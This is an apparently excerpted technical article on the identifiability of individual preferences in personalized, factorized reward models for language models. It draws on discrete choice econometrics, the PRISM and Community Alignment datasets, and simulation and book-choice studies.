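Their first survey asked 368 rail and bus commuters in Britain to make ten choices each between three trips. The trips differed in travel time, fare, crowding, the frequency and length of delays, and whether passengers got free text messages about delays. The standard model implied that 44% of commuters ignored the fare. Hess and colleagues then estimated the second weight instead of fixing it at zero. The log-likelihood rose from −3,162 to −3,055 with six extra parameters, and the lower weight on the fare was small but clearly different from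 zero.

They also fitted a model that kept the zero class but let the other weights vary continuously across people. The estimated shares ignoring the fare, travel time, crowding and the frequency of delays all fell to zero, but the shares were still 48% for the length of delays and 60% for the text messages. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters who made eight choices each, the same change reduced the share ignoring the fare from 39% to 16%. For free wifi it fell only from 94% to 80%, which is plausible because many passengers don't need it.

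These results show that the standard model exaggerates non-attendance, but they do not give its true rate. Hess and colleagues gave the continuous weights a lognormal distribution, partly because it has a long tail and can place many people close to zero. The model may therefore have assigned near-zero weights to some people who really did ignore the fare. Hess and colleagues say their model reduces this confusion without removing it. Hensher, Collins and Greene (2013), in *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance and Common-Metric Aggregation in a Probabilistic Decision Process*, also warn of potential confounding in a model that combines ignored attributes with random weights.

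The distinction matters for prediction. A commuter who ignored the fare because the survey was tedious may still consider it when buying a ticket. Similarly, an annotator who does not check a response's facts will look indifferent to accuracy, but may be annoyed to learn later that the response was wrong.

### Whole responses instead of listed attributes

An annotator compares finished texts. One response may be longer, warmer, more accurate and better organised than the other, and nobody lists these differences or decides how large they should be. The language model that wrote the responses determines which attributes, such as length and caveats, occur together.

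An attribute must also vary before anyone can estimate a taste for it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses independently from a model, as is usual, for each of a set of everyday prompts. Averaged over models, only 15% of these sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values".

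This gives annotators a real choice between values, but any other differences between the responses still depend on the model that wrote them. In one of their examples, a user is struggling with a loss, and one response offers support through faith while the other says that healing takes time. If the religious responses also tend to be warmer, an annotator who only wants warmth will appear to prefer religious ones.

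Zhang and colleagues came closer to a designed experiment in a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries. They prepared 60 prompts and selected three responses for each, one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. Each participant saw 20 randomly drawn prompts and chose among these three responses and a model's default answer. The researchers set the levels of one attribute and gave everyone the same material, apart from translation. But tone and detail could still vary with the values, because the responses were ordinary prose.

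### How researchers collected PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets record which annotator gave which label, so researchers can use them to estimate individual tastes. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. In each conversation, they rated up to four responses to the first prompt, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then supplied two responses at every later turn.

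Kirk and colleagues wanted people to raise the topics that mattered to them, and acknowledge that this freedom "complicates controlled experiments". Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. The material therefore varies with the person, as it did for groups A and B. Their topics still overlapped considerably. In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, and their preferences still differed. But the models answered each participant separately, so the 14 did not judge the same texts.

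The later turns cause a different problem because the attributes on offer depend on the participant's taste, which random assignment prevents in an experiment. A participant who likes cautious answers will probably give the highest rating to a cautious model, and will then compare only that model's responses. Pairs from a single model are also more alike, and Kirk and colleagues found smaller differences in their ratings.

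The researchers did control one attribute, length, by instructing the models to use no more than 50 words so that it would not confound the preferences. Longer responses still scored higher within that limit. Length, formatting, refusals and a few stock phrases together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so the data doesn't record most of what affected the ratings.

PRISM remains in use. *PRISM-X* (2026) relies on it because few datasets have the features that research on personalised preferences requires.

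Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is larger and closer to an experiment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four responses to prompts that the researchers had prepared and to prompts of their own. For the opening turn, a model wrote three of the responses together so that they would differ in values, and the fourth was a default answer. Annotators wrote every later prompt themselves, so in practice only the opening turns can overlap between annotators.

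At least ten people judged the same set of responses for each of 2,582 prompts, which makes at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. In PRISM, each prompt has one annotator, so two people never judge the same pair, and any difference in their estimated tastes comes from comparing their choices on different texts.

The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Respondents to a choice experiment often answer fewer questions, but the medicine experiment has only nine weights to estimate. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted personal weights to both datasets using embeddings of 4,096 numbers.

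The table compares the two datasets with a designed experiment.

| Design element | Confusion it blocks | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher lists the attributes | A feature misses an attribute or mixes several | No list for each response; participants rate their reasons once per conversation | No list; annotators explain 44% of their choices in writing |
| Researcher sets the levels | Attributes depend on tastes or on hidden quality | Only a limit on length; later responses come from the participant's favourite model | Opening responses differ in values by request; the model decides the rest |
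| Attributes are uncorrelated | The effect of an omitted attribute ends up in another weight | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Everyone answers the same questions | Different material looks like different tastes | One annotator per prompt | At least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts |
| Each person answers several questions | A one-off error looks like a stable taste | Median of 19 comparisons | Median of 67 comparisons |

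## What choices identify when features and weights are learned together

The analyst of the medicine experiment knows every attribute and has to estimate only the weights, while a factorized reward model has to estimate the features too. Choices can identify at most the rewards, and many different combinations of weights and features give the same rewards.

### One table of rewards, many factorizations

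Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a simple model of this kind. They replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with several new ones, each of which outputs one feature of the response. Every annotator u has one weight per feature, and the annotator's reward is

r_u(prompt, response) = w_u · φ(prompt, response)

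Training adjusts the network that computes the features and each person's weights together. To adapt the model to a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. In experiments, 10 to 50 comparisons per person were enough.

Now put all the rewards in a table R, with a row for each annotator and a column for each response. Let W be the table of weights, with a row for each annotator, and Φ the table of features, with a row for each response. Then

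R = W Φ′

Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix A⁻¹ can undo. Multiply the weights by A and the features by A⁻¹:

(W A)(A⁻¹ Φ′) = W (A A⁻¹) Φ′ = W Φ′ = R

Although the weights and features have changed, each annotator's reward for each response has not. The choice probabilities are therefore the same, and no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. The simplest case is a change of units, such as doubling a politeness feature and halving everyone's weight on it. Other matrices mix the features. In a model with eight features, A has 64 entries, and almost any values for them leave the rewards unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match.

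As in any logit, pairwise choices also don't determine the level of the rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the same for a model in which each reward has a mean and a variance. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. In a factorized model, we can replace φ(prompt, response) with φ(prompt, response) + c(prompt), where c(prompt) is any list of numbers. Both responses gain w_u · c(prompt), which cancels out of the comparison. A learned feature can therefore be higher on average for medical prompts than for recipes even though the choices give no evidence of a difference.

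### Two annotators and three responses

Suppose two annotators judge three responses to one prompt. Annotator 1's rewards are a and annotator 2's are b. The last two columns contain half their sum and half their difference.

| Response | a | b | m = (a + b)/2 | d = (a − b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the features are a and b, the annotators' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first annotator cares only about a and the second only about b, so they seem to have nothing in common.

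If the features are m and d, the annotators' weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), because a = m + d and b = m − d. The annotators now agree on m and disagree on d. A developer who found that m looked like helpfulness and d like formality would say that both annotators want helpful answers but differ over formality.

Finally, if we halve m and keep d, the weights on m must double to keep the rewards unchanged. The annotators' weights become (2, 1) and (2, −1), so they seem to agree more than they disagree.

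Researchers often measure how similar two weight vectors are by their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is 0 in the first two descriptions and (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 in the third. If we had doubled m instead of halving it, the cosine would have been −0.6. Other multiples of m give every value between −1 and 1. In all these descriptions, annotator 1 prefers the first response to the second with probability 88%, and annotator 2 does so with probability 12%.

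Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems, which factorize a table of users and products. Under one common training objective, the scale of each feature is arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permissible scaling gives any two different products a cosine of zero, so each product resembles only itself. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, because constraining all the vectors to a length of 1 removes the freedom to rescale. For annotators, however, that constraint prevents the model from representing one person's tastes as stronger or more consistent than another's, and surveys suggest that people do differ in this way.

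Some statements about the annotators are true in every description. The first two annotators' weight vectors always differ, because an invertible matrix can't make two different vectors equal. If a third annotator's reward is always the average of the other two, that annotator's weights are halfway between theirs, whether we write them as (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or (2, 0). But we can say the third annotator "cares about only one feature" if the weights are (1, 0) or (2, 0), and not if they are (0.5, 0.5).

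Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be read as a criterion that people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. The invariance undermines this reading. They simulated people who liked or disliked 13 known features, such as a response's length or number of adverbs. A model with 32 learned features predicted the choices of new simulated people fairly well, which is evidence that it had learned useful rewards, but the predictions would have been equally good after multiplication by any A.

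The formula also makes the more basic assumption that everyone has the same features, so any difference between annotators has to appear in the weights. We could instead give everyone a weight of 1 on every feature and let the features differ, by replacing φ_k with w_uk φ_k for annotator u. The annotators would then want the same things but perceive them differently. An annotator who never noticed the ready-made excuse in the email and one who noticed it but didn't mind would have the same row in R.

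### When the annotators judge different pairs

So far the developer has known the whole table R. In real data most of its cells are empty, which creates a separate problem.

Everyone in groups A and B wanted only correct answers. Longer responses were more correct on group A's maths problems and less correct on group B's factual questions. The table shows the reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter one for pairs that differ in length by one unit.

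| Group | Maths pairs | Factual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | No data |
| B | No data | −1 |

One feature is enough to fit both numbers, and there are two ways to do it. The feature can be correctness, which is +1 for the maths pairs and −1 for the factual pairs, with a weight of 1 for both groups, so everyone has the same taste. Or it can be length, which is +1 for both kinds of pair, with a weight of 1 for group A and −1 for group B, so the two groups have opposite tastes.

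An economist whose spreadsheet contained only length could find only the second solution. A reward model that learns its own features could find either, but the choices don't favor the correct one. Both solutions fit the choices perfectly, use one feature and have weights of the same size.

No matrix A turns one solution into the other, because they imply different values for the empty cells. In factual pairs, group A would prefer the shorter response if everyone wants correctness, and the longer one if group A likes length. A few labels from group A on these pairs would distinguish the two solutions. The ambiguity from the matrix A, however, would remain even if every annotator judged every pair.

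In PRISM, each pair of texts is judged by a single participant, so the only link between participants is the network, which computes the features of all texts with the same parameters. How much one participant's choices reveal about another's therefore depends on which texts the network gives similar features.

### A population of tastes

A mixed logit, which estimates only the distribution of weights, has the same ambiguity. In *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, Christensen and Compiani (2026) study demand for products whose appeal depends partly on attributes that are hard to measure, such as visual design or user friendliness. Researchers increasingly replace such attributes with features computed from product images, descriptions or reviews.

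Let e be the table of the true attributes, with a row for each product. Suppose that consumers' weights on them follow a bell curve with mean β̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The utilities that a randomly drawn consumer gets from these attributes, across all products, then also follow a bell curve, with

mean e β̄ and covariance e Σ e′

Nothing else about e or the weights affects the choice probabilities. Christensen and Compiani combine these two quantities with the parameters that do not involve e, such as the average weight on price, and call the result a composite parameter. The covariance has the same form as for listed attributes, x_i′ Σ x_j, but here the researcher knows neither e nor Σ.

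We can again change the features and compensate with the weights. If we replace e with eB, for any invertible B, and each consumer's weights β with B⁻¹β, the mean is still eBB⁻¹β̄ = eβ̄, and the B's cancel out of the covariance in the same way.

How much this matters depends on the number of attributes. With a single attribute, doubling e halves both the mean and the standard deviation of the weights. For example, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 become 0.25 and 0.5. The share of people with a negative weight is 31% in both cases, so the researcher can still tell how divided people are, but not how strongly they feel per unit of the attribute.

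With two attributes, even these shares are arbitrary. If the weights on f₁ and f₂ are independent and normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, then 16% of people dislike f₁ and 50% dislike f₂. The same products can be described by f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ without changing anyone's choices. The weights on these new features both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so 24% of people dislike each one.

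Correlations between tastes have the same problem. If Σ gives tastes some spread in every direction, some B makes the weights uncorrelated with equal variances. Hess and Train could report that buyers who respond to rebates also respond to financing, because rebates and financing are defined outside the model. A similar correlation between two learned features may disappear when we choose different features that fit equally well.

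Christensen and Compiani therefore restrict their method, which includes a correction for imperfect features, to predictions that depend only on the composite parameter, such as how demand responds to prices. They exclude estimates of how much people's preferences for e differ and of what would happen if e changed, because both "have little meaning when e has no natural scale or interpretation". A taste for shorter responses, measured per word, does have a natural scale, however, as long as length is a separate attribute in the model.

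The composite parameter separates shared tastes from varying ones. If everyone puts the same weight on an attribute, it affects the average appeal of the products, eβ̄, but contributes nothing to eΣe′. Given enough data on the same products, the researcher can therefore tell that people differ and in how many independent ways, but not which attributes they differ over.

### Latent classes as one-hot weights

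In the usual latent class model, all classes evaluate the same listed attributes with different weights. A developer who has no list of attributes could instead give each class its own reward function that can depend on the text in any way. This is also a factorized model.

Suppose there are three classes with reward functions ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃. Use these functions as the features, so that φ = (ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃), and give each person a one-hot weight vector, with a 1 for their class and zeros elsewhere. Members of the second class have weights (0, 1, 0), so their reward w_u · φ is ρ₂. The latent class model differs from a factorized model only in how the developer estimates it. It treats a person's class as unknown and averages over the possibilities, while a factorized model fits each person's weights directly.

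Requiring one-hot weights removes nearly all the freedom in A, because only matrices that reorder the classes turn every one-hot vector into another one-hot vector. With enough overlapping data, the developer can therefore learn each class's reward function, apart from the constant for each prompt.

But this does not establish why the classes differ. Annotators 1 and 2 could each stand for a class, with rewards a and b. If the features are a and b, with one-hot weights, the classes respond to entirely different features, but if the features are m and d, they respond to the same features and weigh one of them differently. Both descriptions fit the same model, so we can't use it to determine whether the classes value different attributes or value the same attributes differently.

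One-hot weights may also require more features than necessary. The three anglers, Ana, Ben and Carla, had weights of (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 2) on campgrounds and fish. A model with one-hot weights needs three features, one per angler. But Carla's utility is always two thirds of Ana's plus four thirds of Ben's, so two features are enough. This minimum is the rank of the table, and no choice of A changes it. With rich enough data, a researcher could learn that the anglers differ over two things, but not that these are campgrounds and fish.

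### What each restriction assumes

A developer who only wants predictions can use any of the equivalent solutions, but someone who wants to interpret the weights needs a reason to choose a particular solution. Most published models include a restriction that narrows the choice.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained reward model and, in the simplest version, freezes everything before the final layer. A new final layer turns the embedding into a few "basis rewards", the paper's term for the features. Each annotator's reward is a weighted average of these, with weights required to be zero or positive and to add up to 1.

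The restriction rules out weights such as (1, −1) and (2, 1), but many solutions remain. In the example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a and b are allowed. So are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), if the basis rewards are (9a − b)/8 and (9b − a)/8. Multiplying out the first annotator's reward gives

0.9 (9a − b)/8 + 0.1 (9b − a)/8 = a

The cosine between the annotators' weights is now 0.22. With basis rewards of 3a − 2b and 3b − 2a, the weights become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the cosine rises to 0.92. The annotators look more alike, while the basis rewards become more extreme to compensate. The ambiguity would disappear if, for every basis reward, at least one annotator cared about nothing else, because the basis rewards would then be those annotators' own rewards. That assumption would have to be justified for real people.

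Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use the same kind of weights and describe each basis reward as a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. Their training loss moves a prediction towards 50% when a person's weights are spread over basis rewards that disagree about a pair, which breaks the tie between solutions. With weights of (1, 0) on a and b, the model predicts an 88% chance that annotator 1 will choose the first response over the second. With (0.9, 0.1) on the more extreme basis rewards above, it predicts 81%, although the reward difference is the same. If the annotator really chooses the first response 88% of the time, the loss is lower for the one-hot solution. This method assumes that spread-out weights indicate uncertainty, which is doubtful for a person who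 reliably wants a mixture of two styles.

In Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the weights can take any sign. The researchers noticed that either the weights or the features tended to grow very large during training, and traced this to the freedom in A. To stabilise training, they first arranged the labels in a table of users and pairs and applied a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into patterns ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. They used the leading patterns as starting values for the weights and features. They then penalised the squared weights during training.

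The SVD makes solutions near the starting point more likely but doesn't exclude others. The penalty doesn't fully determine the scale either. Halving every weight and doubling every feature leaves the rewards unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the features could keep growing unless something else in the training limits them.

Separate penalties on weights and features determine the scale. For models that minimise squared errors, Steck and colleagues give an exact solution that is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. But the solution depends on which data the developer collected. Suppose the developer knows the reward differences for two pairs, the first response against the third and the second against the third. They are 3 and 1 for annotator 1, and 1 and 3 for annotator 2. With a very small penalty, the formula gives a cosine of 0.33 between the annotators'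 weights. If the developer adds the pair of the first and second responses, where the differences are 2 and −2, the cosine falls to 0.07, although neither annotator has changed. The cosine also depends on the size of the penalty. With only the original two pairs, raising the penalty's multiplier to 1 increases the cosine to 0.5, and raising it to 2 gives both annotators the same weights.

Another option is to prefer solutions in which most weights are zero. Eldagla and colleagues suggest this for future work, to make the features easier to interpret. In the example, this preference favours a and b, where two of the four weights are zero, over m and d, where none are. But suppose two more annotators join, both with a reward of m. The solution with the most zeros now uses m and either a or b as its features. If it uses a, annotator 1 still cares about only one feature, but annotator 2 now has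 a weight of 2 on m and −1 on a. So the description of the original two annotators depends on who else took part. The assumption that people care about only a few things may also be wrong, as it was for many of the commuters who seemed to ignore the fare.

Eldagla and colleagues avoid the choice in their model, Reward Basis Decomposition. They split each annotator's weights into a shared part w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u. A matrix V converts weights into the direction in the embedding along which the annotator's reward increases. They report only the directions V w̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), which stay the same under any invertible matrix. In the example, they would report a and b directly.

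The split into shared and personal parts still needs a convention, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves every reward unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues use penalties that make the average deviation almost zero, so "shared" means the average over the annotators in the sample. The cosines between the reported directions also depend on the coordinates of the embedding. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that an invertible change of coordinates can alter cosines without losing information. Eldagla and colleagues froze the embedding, which makes the cosines reproducible, but a different pretrained model might give different ones. Comparing predicted choices avoids this problem. The two annotators in the example prefer the same response in two of the three possible pairs, whatever the features are.

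| Restriction | Cosine between annotators 1 and 2 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not negative and add up to 1 (Bose and colleagues) | Anything from 0 to just below 1 | Everyone averages the same basis rewards, and nobody reverses one |
| SVD start and a penalty on weights (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Depends on the course of training | The main patterns in the collected labels are a good guide to the features |
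| Small penalties on weights and features (Steck and colleagues) | 0.33 with two pairs, 0.07 with three | Features that vary more in the collected data deserve a larger scale |
| As many zero weights as possible | 0, until other annotators join | Each person cares about few features |
| Report only rewards (Eldagla and colleagues) | None for the weights | Nothing about the weights, but comparisons need a fixed embedding or a fixed set of pairs |

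### Measured attributes beside learned ones

Economists estimated unmeasured attributes and tastes together long before reward models existed. Athey and Imbens (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models with Multiple Unobserved Choice Characteristics*, trace the idea back to McFadden's work in 1981 and name a 1995 paper by Elrod and Keane among the few that pursued it. In the linear version of their model, person i gets from product j the utility

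U = X_j · β_i + ξ_j · γ_i + ε

Here X_j contains the measured attributes and ξ_j the unmeasured ones, and each person has their own weights on both. The more common model has a single unmeasured attribute with the same weight for everyone. This attribute can make a product more popular, but it cannot explain why some people like the product more than others do.

At the other extreme, a researcher could give every product its own unmeasured attribute. A person's weight on that attribute would be how much they like the product. Athey and Imbens point out that choices could never reveal so many attributes. The equivalent in a reward model is one feature per response, with the weights W equal to the rewards R. One feature per annotator has a similar effect, and Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features may turn into a collection of separate reward models. Limiting the number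 of features is therefore another restriction, and without it a developer could not use the model to predict anything about one annotator from another.

Athey and Imbens also prove that two unmeasured attributes can account for any pattern of choices by people who maximise utility. The proof allows utility to increase with these attributes in any way, so it doesn't mean that two features are enough in a linear model. They ask researchers to say so when they can infer several unmeasured attributes only because of the formula they assumed. A developer who finds eight useful features in a factorized model should be similarly careful, because a more flexible formula might need fewer.

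Barreto and colleagues mention that developers could easily add handcrafted features, such as ones for safety or factuality, to the learned ones. A measured feature has fixed values, so no A can rescale it or mix other features into it, but the weights on measured features are still not reliable estimates of taste.

Consider groups C and D, who don't care about length and disagree about caveats. Their utilities are 2z and −2z, where z is the amount of caveats. Suppose a model has a measured feature for length, x, and one learned feature, f. If f = z, the weights on length and f are (0, 2) for group C and (0, −2) for group D, which is correct. But the learned feature might instead be f = z − 0.5x, the caveats beyond what is usual for a response of that length. Since

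2z = 2 (z − 0.5x) + x

group C's weights are now (1, 2) and group D's are (−1, −2). The rewards are the same for every possible response, including long ones without caveats. Yet group C now appears to like length and group D to dislike it, with the same weights of +1 and −1 as in the model that had no feature for caveats at all. Subtracting some other multiple of x would give other length weights.

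The analyst could require the learned feature to be uncorrelated with length, which is a natural convention. But if caveats increase by half a unit on average for each unit of length, this requirement leads to the second description, which is wrong. Measuring the caveats would show which description is right.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, face this problem with customers of an online wine shop. They group the wines into categories by region, grape and price, and assume that a customer prefers a category they have bought to one they haven't, with a correction for how likely customers were to come across each category. The utility of category j for customer i is

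u = x_j · β_i + α_j + λ_i · f_j + ε

where x_j contains the measured attributes, α_j is the category's general popularity, and f_j contains learned features that could represent style or the prestige of a region. A customer's estimated weight on Bordeaux may therefore include part of a taste for prestige, depending on how the model divides the two.

The popularity term adds a second ambiguity. Raising everyone's weight on Bordeaux by 1 and lowering the popularity of every Bordeaux category by 1 leaves all utilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether customers like Bordeaux on average or those categories happen to be popular. Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the squares of all the parameters, which selects one answer by favouring small values. Their main application, recommending wines, depends only on the total utility.

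## How learned features hide real differences in taste

Groups C and D disagreed about caveats, and this looked like a disagreement about length only because longer responses contained more caveats. If no feature correlates with caveats, the disagreement becomes part of the error term, and two groups with opposite tastes look like one group that chooses at random.

Real differences in taste can also disappear when the model fits every choice well. If annotators write their own prompts, the prompts may reveal who is asking, and a single reward function can then reproduce each person's taste without any personal weights.

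### When a feature barely registers the attribute

Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of caveats and in nothing else that people care about. Members of group C put a weight of +2 on caveats and pick the response with more of them 88% of the time. Members of group D put a weight of −2 on caveats and pick that response 12% of the time. The model has a single feature that should measure caveats, but in some pairs the feature has a higher value for the response with fewer caveats.

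If the feature is right in 75% of pairs, a member of group C picks the response with the higher feature value 69% of the time (0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 12%). The fitted weight is then 0.80 instead of 2.

| Pairs in which the feature is right | Group C picks the response with the higher value | Fitted weights of C and D | Log-likelihood of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | +2.00 and −2.00 | −365 |
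| 90% | 80% | +1.42 and −1.42 | −494 |
| 75% | 69% | +0.80 and −0.80 | −619 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 and 0 | −693 |

The weights shrink because large weights on an unreliable feature lead to confident mistakes. With the 75% feature, a model that kept the true weights would assign 88% probability to choices that occur 69% of the time. Its log-likelihood would be −746, which is worse than tossing a coin. Smaller weights therefore predict better, but anyone who reads them as tastes will conclude that the groups' tastes are much more similar than they are. The fitted model also implies that members of group C choose against their own taste 31% of the time, when the true rate is 12%.

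The same happens with features that vary continuously. Let the feature f and the attribute z both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. The best linear guess of z from f is r f, so a person with weight w on the attribute has the utility

w z = w r f + w (z − r f)

The model can use only the part of an attribute that its learned feature f captures, and the rest joins the error. If f has correlation r with the attribute, people's weights on f are at most about r times their true weights on the attribute, and the variance of those weights across people is at most about r² times the true variance. At a correlation of 0.7, the model misses at least half of the variance in taste.

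The labels still contain the disagreement. Two members of group C who judge the same pairs agree 79% of the time, while a member of C and a member of D agree 21% of the time. If the developer trains the network along with the weights, the network can learn a better feature for caveats from this pattern. It cannot do so if the embedding is frozen, as in the simplest version of LoRe. It also cannot do so if no two annotators judge the same pairs and the network does not already treat responses with caveats as similar.

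### Simulations in which the tastes are known

An economist often has only one choice per person, so they have to infer taste differences from how people substitute. If some readers love thrillers and others avoid them, most buyers of a thriller that goes out of stock will switch to another thriller. A plain logit instead predicts that they will switch to the remaining books in proportion to popularity, as it did with the red and blue buses. A mixed logit can predict the switch to other thrillers, but only if its features place the thrillers close together. If the features place a thriller next to a cookbook, a large spread of weights on them predicts the wrong switches, so the estimated spread shrinks.

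Christensen and Compiani showed that choices determine only a composite of features and tastes. They also simulated what happens when the features are imperfect proxies for the true attributes. In one simulation, 10,000 consumers chose among ten products with two hidden attributes. The consumers' weights on each attribute had a standard deviation of 0.75. The researchers replaced the attributes with proxies whose correlation with them ranged from 1 to 0.7, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

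Christensen and Compiani then asked what share of one product's buyers would switch to a particular other product if the first disappeared. With perfect proxies, the standard estimate centred on the true share, about 5%. It moved away as the proxies got worse, and at the higher levels of error it centred on the prediction of a logit with no random weights on the proxies. The model had a separate constant for each product's popularity, so the proxies could affect its predictions only through the spread of the weights, which had shrunk towards zero. Christensen and Compiani warn that proxy error can therefore defeat the purpose of estimating a mixed logit.

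The other simulation imitated a well-known data set on breakfast cereals, with 24 products in 1,200 markets. An economist had coded each cereal as mushy or not by his own judgement. Christensen and Compiani treated this coding as the truth and gave the model a blurred version of it. At the lowest level of error, mushy cereals averaged 0.95 instead of 1, and the others averaged 0.05 instead of 0. At the highest level, the averages were 0.7 and 0.3.

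The standard method increasingly underestimated how many buyers of one firm's mushy cereals would switch to another firm's mushy cereals. Its 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but at the lowest level of error they would have contained it well under half the time, and when the averages were 0.85 and 0.15, almost never. This is partly because the sample is large, which makes the intervals so narrow that a modest bias can cause them to miss the true value. To make the bias harder to correct, Christensen and Compiani also raised the standard deviation of the taste for mushiness to 2, from an imprecise estimate of 0.53.

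The bias was small for switching between all the products of the two firms, except at high levels of error. Both firms sold both kinds of cereal, so the mistakes largely cancelled out. A model can thus predict aggregate behaviour well while missing most of the difference between people.

In both simulations, the error in the proxies was random. If a real embedding misses an attribute but records others that are correlated with it, part of the disagreement will show up in those attributes instead, as it did with caveats and length.

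### Ten books and a second choice

*Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) reports an experiment that tested different features on the same people. The researchers recruited 10,775 participants online and kept the 9,265 who passed the comprehension questions, finished the survey and spent at least a minute on it. Each participant chose one of ten books, then chose again from the other nine.

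The books were four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books from Amazon's bestseller lists. Participants saw each book's cover, author, genre, year, length and description, along with five reviews. The researchers randomised the books' order and prices for each participant, with prices between $3 and $7. The choices were hypothetical, but participants mostly chose books from the genre they had earlier named as their favourite.

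The researchers estimated each model from the first choices alone, then used it to predict the second choices. They used pretrained networks to extract features from the books' covers and texts, and reduced the features to a few principal components, the directions in which the books' embeddings vary most. They chose among the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The error in the table is the root mean square difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual shares of people switching from each book to each other book.

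| Features with weights that vary over people | AIC on first choices | Error on second choices | Reduction from plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain logit) | 41,006.7 | 9.1 | |
| Genre | 41,000.7 | 8.4 | 7.7% |
| Length and year | 40,990.7 | 8.1 | 11.7% |
| Covers, best network by AIC | 40,990.5 | 8.5 | 7.0% |
| Titles, sentence encoder | 40,998.3 | 8.7 | 4.3% |
| Descriptions, sentence encoder | 40,986.4 | 7.6 | 17.0% |
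| Reviews, word counts | 40,997.1 | 8.2 | 9.8% |
| Reviews, sentence encoder | 40,981.9 | 7.0 | 23.0% |

The sentence encoder is a network that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, even if they use different words. Length and year were the best listed attributes by AIC. The features that the sentence encoder extracted from reviews had the lowest AIC and the lowest error of all the specifications.

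The participants and their choices were the same in every row, so only the features can explain why the amount of useful variation in taste differed between models. A researcher with only the titles would have found less variation in readers' tastes than one with the reviews. The features also affected which attributes readers seemed to differ over. When only the weights on length and year could vary between people, letting them vary improved the fit considerably. When Compiani and colleagues added listed attributes to the review features, the estimated variance of every added weight was zero.

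Even the best model missed much of the variation. The next table gives the share of people who chose a second book of the same genre as their first, calculated from the results for three of the books.

| First choice | Actual share | Plain logit | Length and year | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* (self-help) | 60.2% | 24.9% | 36.2% | 43.5% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 63.1% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
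| *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King* (fantasy) | 51.8% | 17.1% | 20.9% | 22.1% |

Poor features are only part of the reason. The researchers knew each book's genre exactly, and participants clearly sorted by genre, but letting tastes for genre vary reduced the error by just 7.7%. With one first choice per person, the model could estimate taste differences only from how choices shifted as prices and positions changed. Compiani and colleagues suspect that this variation was too small for some of the books. A small estimated spread in tastes can therefore result from too little data as well as from a poor feature.

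Christensen and Compiani reanalysed the experiment and found signs of the same collapse as in their simulations. The model with review features identified the most common second choice for four of the ten books, and correcting for imperfect proxies raised this to seven. For the three books that only the corrected model got right, the uncorrected model always predicted the most popular book overall, *Please Tell Me*, which is the kind of mistake a plain logit makes.

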